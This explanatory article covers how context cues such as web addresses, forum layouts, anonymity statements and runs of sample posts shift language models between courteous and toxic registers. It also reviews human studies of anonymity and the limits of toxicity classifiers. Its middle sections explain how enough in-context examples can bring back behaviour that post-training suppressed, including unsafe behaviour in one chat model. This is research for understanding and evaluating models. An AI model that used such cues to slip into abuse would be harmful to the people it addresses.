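# Context cues that switch language models between accountable and anonymous registers

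## What accountable and anonymous registers are, and how toxicity is measured

Language models learn to write from large collections of human text. Some of the writers signed their work and could lose standing over it, while others were anonymous. The two groups write differently, and a model trained on both kinds of text can produce either. Researchers have tried to find out what makes a model switch between them. Possible cues include the web address at the top of a document, the layout of a forum thread, an instruction to play an internet troll, and a statement that nobody is watching.

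Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, because two sources disagree. On the discussion page behind an encyclopedia article, an editor who uses her own name replies that it opened in 1932, that the newspaper giving 1929 confused the opening with the signing of the contract, and that she has added the engineer's report as a citation. Someone on an anonymous message board replies, "1932, moron, the paper gives the contract date". Both replies give the same date and explanation, but the second lacks the courtesy and the citation that others could check. The second writer has nothing to lose by being wrong or unpleasant, though plenty of people on such boards would have given the date without the insult.

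### Register, and what "anonymous" runs together

Biber and Conrad's *Register, Genre, and Style* defines a register as a variety of language associated with a particular situation of use. It describes each register by its situation, the linguistic features common in it, and the function that connects the two. The features follow from the situation. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because people are addressing each other, while a news report has few of them because its author addresses no one in particular. Registers differ mainly in how often a feature appears, so one swearword does not mark a text as a message-board post. Biber and Conrad distinguish register from dialect, which belongs to a group of speakers rather than a situation, but toxicity classifiers handle this distinction badly.

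The differences can be large even for trivial features. *Register as a predictor of linguistic variation* (Biber, 2012) compared how often people keep the optional "that" in sentences such as "I thought that you did it". Speakers in conversation kept it in 14% of cases, newspaper writers in 73% and academic writers in 94%. The average of the three is about 60%, which is not close to any of them. Biber was criticising grammars that report such averages as facts about English, but the same problem applies to language models, because a model's average rudeness across all prompts may not match its behaviour in any actual setting.

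Accountable register is the style typical of writers who can be identified and can lose standing for what they write. Anonymous register is typical of writers who can't be traced, and it need not be abusive. But the word "anonymous" tends to cover three separate facts about a text at once: nobody can trace the author, the author has no lasting reputation, and the genre permits rudeness.

The imageboard 4chan has all three, though not completely. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset of 134.5 million posts from its "Politically Incorrect" board, /pol/. Posting requires no account, and the great majority of users give no name. However, 4chan logs posters' IP addresses and hands them over under subpoena, so posters are anonymous to each other but not to the service. Reputation is mostly absent because the site deletes threads within days and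 the ID that /pol/ attaches to a user's posts lasts for only one thread. A user who wants a lasting identity can add a tripcode, a code computed from a password, which lets other readers recognise them across threads without learning their name. As for rudeness, the board has very little moderation and serves to contain material that even other 4chan users find distasteful.

On Wikipedia, people who are hard to trace can still write in the encyclopedia's register. The site has a rule against personal attacks, and *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) measured how common they are. When ten people labelled each of 37,611 randomly chosen comments from its discussion pages, the majority judged 0.9% to be attacks. Unregistered contributors were not the main cause of the attacks. *A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019) studied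 people who edit through Tor, software that conceals where a connection comes from. It describes them asking technical questions at the Reference Desk, debating policy and accusing administrators of misconduct. Making such accusations under a known name may be risky.

Pseudonymous forums fall between accountable and anonymous settings. Reddit users, for example, write under lasting invented names and collect karma, a running total of other users' votes. Readers don't know who they are, but users have a reason to protect an account built up over ten years. It is uncertain how much this restrains them. *Is it a Qoincidence?* (2020) examined Voat, a site modelled on Reddit with its own user accounts, and found that 39.9% of posts in four general communities scored above 0.5 on an automatic toxicity scale, a share similar to that on /pol/. In a Voat community devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory,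 the share was 23.3%. A lasting username evidently did not guarantee an accountable manner, and the gap between communities on one site suggests that topic and local custom also matter.

The distinction matters for experiments on models. A prompt that places the model on 4chan changes traceability, reputation and custom together, while a prompt stating only that the author's name will not appear changes traceability and perhaps reputation. If only the 4chan prompt produces abuse, the model has responded to a genre, and anonymity itself may have had little effect.

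### Models that continue text and models that answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, its first and longest training phase, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. A model with only this training is called a base model, and it continues whatever document it is given. It continues an encyclopedia article with more of the article and a message board thread with something like the next post, even if that post would be unwelcome. A context cue is anything in the input that indicates what kind of text, author or audience is involved. One simple cue is a source label, such as a web domain placed before the text.

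Both kinds of writing are plentiful in the training data. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) divides a large English web collection by register, using labels from an automatic classifier. It lists about 314 billion tokens of interactive discussion, the category that covers forums, and 695 billion tokens from wikis and other informational sites. The labels record what a text is for but don't record whether its author could be traced, so the figures show only that the training data contains a very large amount of text from both settings.

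Developers turn a base model into a chat model by post-training, in which the model learns from examples of good answers and from ratings of its own answers. The chat model responds to requests instead of continuing them, and its usual manner is courteous and close to the accountable register. Users can ask for another manner with a persona prompt, which is an instruction to speak as a given person or type of person. A rude continuation from a base model may show only that the model accurately predicted what such a page contains, while a rude answer from a chat model shows that post-training did not keep the model courteous in that context.

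### How researchers score toxicity

Reading thousands of model outputs by hand is slow and unpleasant, so most studies use a classifier to judge them. The usual choice has been the Perspective API, an online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation, and it returns a score from 0 to 1 for any short text. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study the service, 61 of which use it to evaluate language models.

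Researchers commonly call a text toxic if Perspective scores it above 0.5. *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used that threshold with 100,000 sentence openings that became a standard test of whether models produce abusive text, and *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, still used it. Gehman and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with their own judgement. On 100 web documents, three of them agreed with Perspective 88% of the time, with a correlation of 0.83. On 100 texts generated by GPT-2, an early base model, agreement fell to 80% and the correlation to 0.65. These samples are small, but the drop matters because later studies used Perspective to score machine-written text.

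Researchers disagree about what the score means. Gehman and colleagues treated it as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated the model. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the texts were toxic, a proportion found in no real corpus. Suppose that 1 text in 50 is toxic in another collection, and that the two collections differ only in this proportion. A score of 0.9, which means odds of 9 to 1 in the balanced collection, then corresponds to odds of 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16%. A score of 0.5 corresponds to 2%, the same as for a text picked at random. The score can still rank texts, but a score above 0.5 does not mean that a text is probably toxic.

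Other instruments share some of these problems. Detoxify, an open classifier that researchers can run locally, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". A newer practice is to use a second language model as a judge. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which are built for this kind of screening, apply a written policy supplied in the prompt. This is more flexible but, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, it leaves the definition to whoever wrote the prompt. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) notes that such judgments vary with the model, the phrasing of the prompt and the language, and that they correlate with Perspective's scores. The correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because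 two instruments can make the same mistakes.

### What the scores miss

The best-documented mistakes concern surface features. Classifiers rely heavily on swearwords and slurs. They also give too high a toxicity score to African American English and to sentences that merely mention a minority identity, such as "I am a gay man", an early example published by Jigsaw's own researchers. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective also wrongly flags reclaimed slurs and counterspeech (replies that oppose hateful remarks). They cannot say why the bias arises, because Jigsaw did not document who labelled the training data or under what instructions.

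Toxicity classifiers miss politely worded cruelty. If the encyclopedia editor had replied that most contributors manage to read the report before raising such matters, she would have insulted the questioner without using a single word that a classifier would catch. Hartmann and colleagues cite some direct evidence of this problem in text by identifiable authors, a study of congressional tweets in which Perspective, at its best threshold, reached an F1 score of only 0.33 against human judgments of incivility. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are uncivil with the share of uncivil texts that are flagged, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Perspective also scores each text in isolation, so two friends who call each other morons get the same score as two enemies. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark usually called HELM, acknowledged that toxicity is better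 judged with more context than its own evaluation had, and chose Perspective partly because its limitations were well known. The service also processed only the first 501 characters of its input, so the score for a long answer might reflect little more than a courteous opening.

These faults are a bigger problem for a study of register than random errors, which tend to cancel when a researcher compares many outputs with and without a cue. Errors tied to swearwords and dialect do not cancel, because those features are likely to change when a model starts writing like a message board user. A rise in the toxicity score can therefore reflect coarser vocabulary with no added hostility, and an unchanged score can miss contempt expressed in well-written prose. The score also does not measure deceit or free-riding, which violate the norms of most forums.

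Google and DeepMind, among others, have reported that they also used Perspective to remove flagged text before pretraining. A developer that then graded the finished model with Perspective could not tell from the grade what the filter had wrongly removed or let through.

Comparisons over time are even less reliable, because Jigsaw retrained the service without announcing every change. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts openings in February 2023, more than two years after the original scoring. The number labelled toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676 in their table, a drop of 46%, though their text gives 49%. When they rescored the same stored outputs of the 37 models in HELM, one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place on the main toxicity measure.

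Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the Perspective API will close after December 31, 2026, with no help for users moving to another tool. Jigsaw's stated reasons are that AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. After the closure, researchers will not be able to score new models on the old scale or rescore an old model's outputs to check whether a published difference was real. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, which provide a fixed reference but cannot be used to score new text. The most trustworthy comparisons are within a single study, where researchers scored outputs with and without the cue using the same version of the same tool.

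### Style or disposition

If a model is courteous when it writes as an encyclopedia editor and abusive when it writes as a board poster, its civility may be a style, which changes with the genre, rather than a disposition. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across a range of situations, including ones that invite the opposite. A change of register alone does not show that civility is only a style, because a writer can change register and stay civil. The editor from the bridge example could log on to the anonymous board, drop the citation and the full sentences, and write "1932, paper has the contract date" without insulting anyone. It is an open question whether language models can also change register and stay civil, or whether a cue that changes their manner of writing also changes how they treat the people they write to and about.

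## Whether anonymity makes human writing less civil

A language model can learn a link between anonymity and rudeness only if its training text contains one. Most people assume it does, and demands for real-name rules on social media rest on the same assumption. Research on human writers supports it less firmly than its popularity suggests. Results depend on the kind of anonymity tested and the behaviour measured, and the group's customs often seem to matter more than either.

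### Release from restraint, or conformity to the group

In *The Online Disinhibition Effect*, the psychologist Suler (2004) gave the best-known version of the popular view that people say things online that they would hold back in person, and proposed six reasons why they do. With "dissociative anonymity", people can keep their online conduct separate from the rest of their lives and so avoid answering for it. Because they are invisible to each other, they don't face the frowns and sighs of the person they are addressing. The delay between messages lets them post something hostile and leave before the reply arrives. Readers also imagine a voice and a face for a stranger, so an exchange can feel like a conversation inside their own heads. Some come to treat online life as a game whose rules don't apply offline. Finally, text hides the dress and surroundings that mark someone as an authority,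 which makes others more willing to speak out and to misbehave.

Only the first of these reasons requires a hidden identity. Two colleagues who email each other under their own names still can't see each other, and each can wait a day before replying. Suler also says that disinhibition can produce both insults and threats, which he calls toxic disinhibition, and confessions and unusual acts of kindness, which he calls benign disinhibition. So the theory predicts that anonymous writing will be less restrained, but not necessarily ruder. Suler's paper is conceptual and has no data, so it doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

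In Suler's view, a man who is calm in person and aggressive online has shown two sides of himself, each tied to a setting and neither more genuine than the other. Suler rejects the idea that people reveal their true selves when they lose their inhibitions, and doubts that there is even a single "online self", since people behave differently by email, in a chat room and in a fantasy game.

Reicher, Spears and Postmes offered a rival account in 1995, the social identity model of deindividuation effects (SIDE). "Deindividuation" is the older idea that people who can't be told apart lose their self-awareness and, with it, their self-control. Under SIDE, they keep both. As *Conforming to the Flaming Norm in the Online*, a student thesis, explains the model, members of an anonymous group are hard to distinguish, so they start to think of themselves more as group members than as individuals and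 conform to what they take the group's norms to be.

The two accounts make different predictions about anonymous groups whose members expect kindness, such as a forum where people with a chronic illness advise each other without giving names. If anonymity mainly removes restraint, posts there should be franker than usual, some kinder and some crueller. If it mainly strengthens conformity, posts should be kinder. Both accounts predict insults on a board where members routinely insult each other, so the rude boards that give anonymity its reputation are poor places to test which account is right.

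### Experiments that vary anonymity

In the classic demonstration of deindividuation, Zimbardo (1969) asked participants to give electric shocks to other participants. Those who wore hoods and loose smocks delivered longer shocks than those who wore their own clothes and a name tag. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak (2012), in *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition*, describe this experiment and then show that later findings about online conversation contradict each other. In one study, anonymous internet users flamed (wrote hostile messages) more often than people talking face to face. In another, users flamed more when the researchers disclosed their names or addresses. The first study is also hard to interpret, because online and face-to-face conversation differ in far more than whether people know who is speaking.

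Lapidot-Lefler and Barak tried to separate the effects of anonymity, visibility and eye contact. They put 142 students from two Israeli institutions into random pairs and asked each pair to agree on a solution to a dilemma by online chat. Some pairs exchanged identifying details, some could see each other from the side by webcam, and some had to keep almost constant eye contact through a camera mounted on the screen. The experiment tested all eight combinations of these factors. The researchers measured hostility through the students' own reports, expert ratings of the transcripts and an analysis of the text.

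Lack of eye contact significantly affected hostility (F = 3.02, p < .01). Anonymity alone did not, but its effect depended on whether the partners could see each other's eyes. According to Scientific American, participants were twice as likely to be hostile when their eyes were hidden, and anonymous pairs rarely made threats when they kept eye contact.

The study split 142 students across eight conditions, so each had only about 18 students, or nine pairs, and a moderate effect of anonymity could easily have gone undetected. The eye-contact result is also of limited use for understanding training data, because hardly anyone makes eye contact with readers while writing for the web, whether they are editing Wikipedia under their own name or posting on 4chan. The lack of eye contact therefore can't explain why one website is harsher than another, though it may help explain why people are harsher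 in writing than in conversation.

Lapidot-Lefler and Barak distinguish having no name from being unidentifiable, which is more useful for studying language models. Someone who signs as "Daniel" and reveals nothing else is still practically unknown to strangers. A name above a post may therefore be weak evidence that its author has anything to lose.

Other experiments have varied both anonymity and the example that a group sets. Zimmerman and Ybarra (2016), in *Online Aggression*, had participants play a word-unscrambling game in groups and then write a blog post about it. Anonymous participants were more aggressive than identifiable ones, as the popular view predicts, but the size of the gap seemed to depend on whether participants saw an aggressive or a neutral example.

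*Beyond Anonymity* reports an experiment in which people discussed gun rights on a purpose-built social media platform. It separates personal anonymity (readers don't know who you are) from social anonymity (readers don't know which side you belong to). Personal anonymity did not make the discussions less civil. When personally anonymous users could see each other's political networks, the discussions became more rational and less uncivil. This fits the SIDE claim that group identity matters more once individual identity is hidden, but doesn't clearly confirm it, because conformity to partisan norms could just as easily have made the discussions worse.

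### What changes when anonymity stays the same

If group norms mostly determine how civil people are, incivility should vary widely among people who are equally hard to trace. Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, with an experiment they designed to test something else. They recruited 667 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each a five-minute quiz. Half received easy questions. The other half received questions that were nearly impossible in the time allowed, answered about two of the fifteen correctly, and learned that they had done worse than average. A questionnaire confirmed that the hard quiz left people angrier and more tense.

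Everyone then joined a comment thread beneath an article that urged women to vote for Hillary Clinton. The first three comments were either civil or abusive. Two experts, who did not know which condition each post came from, judged the 791 resulting posts against CNN's commenting rules. They counted a post as trolling if it was offensive, irrelevant or likely to provoke an angry response.

| | Civil opening comments | Abusive opening comments |
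|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 35% trolling | 47% trolling |
| Hard quiz | 49% trolling | 68% trolling |

In Cheng and colleagues' statistical model, a bad mood raised the odds of trolling by 89% and an abusive opening to the discussion raised them by 68%. Every participant wrote under a randomly assigned username such as "User1234", so the share of trolling posts almost doubled without any change in how traceable the writers were.

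The experiment can't show whether real names would have lowered the rate, since nobody used one. The 35% baseline was high partly because the definition included off-topic remarks and participants had to comment to complete the task. Still, the effect of the opening comments is directly relevant to language models. A model trained on such threads can learn that abuse tends to follow abuse, because the text includes the earlier comments, though it rarely shows the writer's mood.

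The same pattern appeared in 16.5 million real comments posted on CNN.com between December 2012 and August 2013. Users with no previously flagged posts wrote 26% of the posts that other readers flagged for abuse. Cheng and colleagues also compared pairs of users with clean records who had taken part in the same discussion. If one of them had a post flagged there, the chance that their next post elsewhere would also be flagged was 4.6%, against 2.1% for the other. The chance was also higher, at 2.2% against 1.7%, for users who had only replied in a part of the discussion where someone else had a post flagged. This exposure effect is small, and the comparison is observational, but it suggests that other people's behavior in one discussion can influence how someone writes in the next.

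Anonymity does have a large effect on whether people do their share of group work. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 120 people played a video game in groups of five. Players earned rewards by picking apples, which grew more slowly as a nearby river became polluted. Cleaning the river took time away from picking, so each player did best if somebody else cleaned it.

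In the identifiable version, every player had a different colour and the screen showed how much each had cleaned recently. In the anonymous version, the other players looked alike and people could see only their own contribution. Identifiable groups cleaned more, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (F(1, 310) = 199.4, which does not measure the size of the difference). They also collected more apples, partly because they took turns at the river. Software agents trained to care about reputation showed the same difference.

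In the identifiable version, a stable colour and a visible record were enough, and no player needed to reveal a name. The result is therefore about reputation within the group and provides little evidence about traceability to a real person. The two versions also differed in how much players knew about each other's work, and the experiment does not separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of recognition. Free-riding, in this case leaving the cleaning to others, violates a norm but produces no rude text for a model to learn from.

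### Named and unnamed commenters outside the laboratory

The strongest field evidence against the popular view comes from online petitions. In *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016) examined 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions on the German site openPetition. Signers had to give the site their real name and address, but they could choose to show the public only a postcode, and 29.2% of commenters did. The researchers measured aggression with a list of 1,481 insults, swearwords and expressions of disgust. About 21% of comments contained at least one.

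Rost and colleagues found that petition commenters who showed their names were slightly more aggressive than those who hid them. The difference remained when they compared comments on the same petition, so it did not arise only because named people signed angrier petitions. They explain it through norm enforcement. People who attack a politician or company over a perceived injustice believe they are right, so they have little reason to hide, and a signed attack carries more weight and earns more recognition. The gap was widest in controversial petitions, in petitions connected to a media scandal and among commenters who used the language of fairness, which is consistent with this explanation.

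The researchers acknowledge that the effect was small, and they make no causal claim. People chose whether to show their names, and those who did may have been angrier to begin with. The site knew even the hidden names. The word list also counted "disgusting" when a commenter applied it to a deportation policy, and it is doubtful whether morally condemning an institution belongs in the same category as calling another commenter a moron. Only 4% of the petitions targeted an individual person. The study therefore provides little evidence about how named people treat each other in a discussion, but it shows that a large body of signed text can contain plenty of harsh language.

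A legal requirement avoids the problem of self-selection because users have no choice. South Korea introduced a real-name verification law in 2007. Rost and colleagues cite a natural experiment in which the law reduced aggressive comments among some groups of users but not others, depending on characteristics such as how often they commented. If anonymity were the main cause of online aggression, one would expect a broader improvement.

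### How toxic the anonymous boards are

4chan is still often uncivil. Papasavva and colleagues ran the posts in their /pol/ dataset through the Perspective API and found that 37% of those containing text scored above 0.5 for toxicity. The share fell to 27% for "severe toxicity", a measure that is less sensitive to friendly uses of swearwords, so some of the board's toxicity may be coarse vocabulary with little hostility behind it. But 35% scored above 0.5 for insults, so vocabulary is unlikely to account for most of the toxicity.

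Figures for other sites give some sense of scale, although few of them use the same measure.

| Venue | What readers know about the writer | Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan's /pol/ | Usually nothing | Perspective toxicity above 0.5 | 37% | Papasavva and colleagues |
| Voat, four general communities | Lasting username | Perspective toxicity above 0.5 | 39.9% | *Is it a Qoincidence?* |
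| Voat, a QAnon community | Lasting username | Perspective toxicity above 0.5 | 23.3% | *Is it a Qoincidence?* |
| CNN.com comments | Username | Readers flagged the post | 3.5% | Cheng and colleagues |
| CNN.com comments | Username | Moderators deleted the post | 23% | Cheng and colleagues |
| Wikipedia discussion pages | Username or IP address | Most human raters saw a personal attack | 0.9% | Wulczyn and colleagues |

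Reader flags miss some of the trolling in CNN's comment section, so they don't show that /pol/ is ten times as toxic. A post is flagged only if a reader notices it and bothers to report it. Two experts, one of them an author of the study, labelled 500 CNN posts, half of which readers had flagged. They agreed with almost all the flags but also found trolling in the unflagged posts, in nearly half of them if the study interprets its published precision of 0.66 and recall of 0.94 correctly. Deletions are no better as a measure, because moderators tended to remove whole discussions, including the harmless posts.

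Moderation also changes what a model can learn from a site. CNN's moderators deleted 79% of the posts that readers had flagged. A web crawler that visited afterwards would have collected a more courteous discussion than the one that took place. A moderated site looks civil partly because moderators removed text, and the text that remains doesn't contain the information a model would need to separate their effect from the writers' own restraint.

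Anonymity and incivility do not always go together, even within 4chan. The site had 70 boards in January 2020. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016) calls /pol/ a "containment board", a role that makes sense only if users of the other boards expect something different. /pol/ therefore may not represent anonymous writing in general.

A comparison within /pol/ would be more informative. About a million posts, or 0.7% of the dataset, carry a tripcode, the board's optional signature. The dataset also includes toxicity scores, so a researcher could check whether users with a reputation on the board write more politely than those without one. The two groups might differ in other ways, but they would share the same venue and customs.

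### The link that a model could learn

A model's training data doesn't directly show whether a site logs IP addresses or whether an author could lose a job over a post. It does include cues in the text, such as a web address, the word "Anonymous" in a name field, the page layout and earlier comments in the thread. On /pol/ these cues all appear alongside a high rate of abuse, so a model can easily learn to associate them with abuse. That association is with the venue and its manners rather than with whether the author could be traced. The evidence on whether being untraceable makes people less civil is weak and inconsistent.

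A model that had learned only from how people behave should therefore react strongly to a prompt that resembles a /pol/ thread and much less to a plain statement that its name will not appear. But people also write about anonymity, and many claim that it makes others cruel. A model could learn this belief from newspaper columns and psychology textbooks and then act on it when a prompt mentions anonymity, even if the belief poorly describes how anonymous people write.

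## Why a text predictor would switch register, and what would count as a stable disposition

A base model has to predict the next words of a document without being given the author's identity, even though those words depend heavily on who the author is. After "the bridge opened in 1932", an encyclopedia editor may next cite the engineer's report, while a /pol/ user may call someone a moron. To predict both kinds of text well, a model must use whatever the earlier words indicate about their source. This is enough to explain why a base model changes register, and a simple probability calculation shows how large the change could be.

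### Predicting a post by weighing its possible sources

Suppose that text comes from several kinds of source, such as encyclopedia editors, newspaper columnists and anonymous board users. The probability of a continuation is then a weighted average over them:

p(text | context) = Σₛ p(s | context) × p(text | s, context)

The vertical bar means "given", and the sum runs over every source s. p(s | context) is the probability that the source is s, given everything in the prompt, and p(text | s, context) is the probability that this source would continue with that text. The equation follows from the rules of probability and holds for any collection of text. The only claim about language models is that a well-trained one approximates it.

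A context cue can make a source more probable, as when a page layout suggests a message board. It can also change what a given source would write next. In Cheng and colleagues' study, for instance, participants trolled more in threads that opened with abuse.

By Bayes' rule, a cue makes a source more probable to the extent that the cue is more common in that source's text than elsewhere. So a web address can cue a rude register if it reliably comes before rude text, even if the address has nothing to do with manners. A statement that the author's name will not appear may be weak evidence of an imageboard, because imageboard users have little reason to write it, while surveys and peer-review forms include it routinely.

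Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the average as an integral over the author's hidden state, which includes emotions, beliefs and goals. They tested this description on seven pairs of open models, each a base model and its chat version. If a model has learned the real distribution of human messages, those messages should be about as predictable to it as its own output. This was nearly true of the base models. For the chat versions, human messages were much less predictable than their own output, which was very predictable.

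A toy experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows how a model can learn about authors that nobody has labelled. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without bylines, and trained a small neural network to predict them.

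Of the articles the network then generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. Taken together, the network's articles did not describe its toy world consistently, but most individual articles did. Andreas adds that real models infer their authors less reliably, since they can contradict themselves within a single document.

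### How far a single cue can move the output

The size of the effect depends on how different the sources are and how strongly the cue separates them. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that accountable text is toxic 1% of the time and anonymous text 20% of the time, and that 5% of all text is anonymous. With no cue, the model produces toxic text at the average rate:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

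About half of the toxic text comes from a source that supplies only a twentieth of the total.

Now add a cue that is 30 times likelier in anonymous text than in accountable text. The odds that the text is anonymous start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and the cue multiplies them by 30. They become 30 to 19, which is a probability of 30/49, or 61%. The toxic rate rises accordingly:

0.39 × 1% + 0.61 × 20% = 12.6%

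Toxic text is now more than six times as common, although the cue contained no rude words and nothing inside the model has changed.

Several weak cues can have the same effect as one strong cue. Suppose the prompt contains sample posts, each of which the anonymous source is twice as likely to produce as the accountable one. Two posts multiply the odds of the anonymous source by 4, five posts by 32 and ten posts by 1,024. If that source starts out improbable, the first few posts barely affect the output, the next few change it quickly, and further posts make little difference. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports this S-shaped curve in experiments that manipulated models' personas in five domains.

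### Two ways post-training could make a model civil

A developer who wants a courteous model could change either term of the equation. Post-training might cut the anonymous source's prior probability (its probability before any cue) from 5% to 0.05% and leave its toxic rate at 20%, or it might cut the toxic rate to 2% and leave the prior at 5%. The table gives the share of toxic output in each case.

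| | No cue | One cue, 30 times likelier in anonymous text | 11 sample posts | 30 sample posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.95% | 12.6% | 19.8% | 20% |
| Anonymous source made rarer | 1.01% | 1.3% | 10.6% | 20% |
| Anonymous source made politer | 1.05% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2% |

The two post-trained models are indistinguishable in ordinary use, and after a single strong cue, the one with the rarer anonymous source looks slightly better. The difference between them appears only as evidence accumulates. Each sample post doubles the odds of the anonymous source, so making that source a hundred times rarer delays the change by about seven posts, which multiply the odds by 128. After thirty posts, that model is as toxic as it would have been without post-training.

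If post-training has only made the anonymous source rarer, the model's civility is a style that belongs to its default source and disappears when the context points to a different one. Civility is closer to a disposition if post-training has made the anonymous source politer, because the model can then write like a board user, with clipped sentences and no citations, and still produce toxic text only 2% of the time.

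Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to measure which of these changes post-training makes. They studied in-context learning, the way a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, and fitted an equation with the same ingredients as the table. It has a prior for each kind of text and a probability that each kind assigns to the next example. It also has a coefficient K for how much the model takes from each example. With two kinds of text, n examples change the odds as follows:

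odds after n examples = prior odds × (likelihood ratio per example)^(K × n)

In the invented example, the likelihood ratio is 2 and K is 1. By fitting the equation to a model before and after post-training, Arora and colleagues could estimate whether the prior or the probabilities within each kind of text had changed.

The first experiments used small models trained from scratch on five artificial sources. Further training on one source strongly raised the models' prior for it, and small amounts of this training left their knowledge of the other sources largely intact. Larger models needed more of it before the prior moved. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, also changed the models' predictions within every source, including the one it was supposed to favour. So the post-training method may determine whether a model becomes civil by favouring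 a civil source or by changing its predictions within every source.

Arora and colleagues then compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The chat version had a lower prior on unsafe behaviour, but enough examples in the prompt still brought that behaviour back. They conclude that real post-training only changes the prior, which corresponds to the second row of the table.

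That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because it rests on one fairly small model from 2024. Across the seven chat models Arora and colleagues tested, three other curves fitted the data about as well, including some with no Bayesian interpretation. They say they have not proven that language models are Bayesian learners. Their tests covered harmful requests and personality questions, not rudeness on forums. They suggest that developers may have used too little computing power on post-training compared with pretraining. If that is the reason, newer models with much heavier post-training could behave differently.

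### What the arithmetic leaves out

The 2% ceiling in the bottom row of the table depends on treating anonymous writers as a single group. Suppose instead that some are rude and write toxic text half the time, while the rest are polite and do so 1% of the time. If 39% of anonymous writers are rude, the overall rate is 20%. If post-training cuts that share to 2%, the overall rate falls to 2%, as in the table. But a prompt full of insults could indicate that the writer is rude and raise the toxic rate to 50%.

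A source may therefore seem politer only because its rude members have become rarer. Testing with a single kind of cue cannot rule this out, so researchers have to try both cues that indicate anonymity without rudeness, such as a blank name field, and cues that are themselves rude. A model that stays civil only with the first kind is civil in a narrower range of contexts than one that stays civil with both.

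The example also treats each sample post as independent evidence. Thirty posts from one thread share a topic and slang, so a reader learns much less about the source from the thirtieth than from the first. The coefficient K in Arora and colleagues' equation can make the response slower overall, but it can't make the response weaken from post to post. The example assumes a fixed rate of toxicity within each source, although an abusive thread can raise it.

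A bigger problem is that a chat model may no longer behave like a text predictor. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) compares base models with versions trained further on human ratings of their answers. These versions were consistently worse at predicting text in a range of domains, and additional training on prediction did not bring them back to the base models' level. A model that predicts human text poorly can't be a simple reweighting of human sources.

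Kang and colleagues propose that post-training makes the personality part of the author's hidden state largely independent of the context, so the model keeps one voice whatever the prompt contains. The cue would still be present, but p(s | context) would hardly change in response. This conflicts with Arora and colleagues' finding that examples can still bring suppressed behaviour back. Both results could be right if short prompts rarely shift a chat model's voice but long runs of examples often do. That difference matters when researchers ask chat models to imitate real users. Kang and colleagues' evidence concerns how badly chat models imitate ordinary people, so it doesn't show that the models would stay civil under pressure.

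### Simulators, roles and personas

The equation describes a model's output. Several researchers go further and describe the model as playing characters, partly to explain why its behaviour can change so completely.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to an improvising actor. A hidden prompt describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as such a character would. As the conversation grows, the user's text adds to this description or overrides it, and the role changes. They call the model and its sampling procedure a "simulator" and the characters "simulacra", terms already circulating online in 2022.

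Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the idea with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object at the start, but a model asked to think of an object need not have picked one and only has to give answers that are consistent with each other. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. They suggest the same is true of character. At any point, a range of characters fits the conversation so far, and each new sentence narrows the range.

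So a user who provokes a chatbot into abuse has not uncovered its real personality. The abuse shows that the training text contained abusive people, but Shanahan and colleagues deny that the base model has any "true authentic voice", so the courteous manner would be no more authentic than the abusive one. Suler reached a similar conclusion about people who are calm in person and aggressive online. Shanahan and colleagues restrict their account to base models, before any post-training, so it leaves open whether post-training can give a model a more lasting character.

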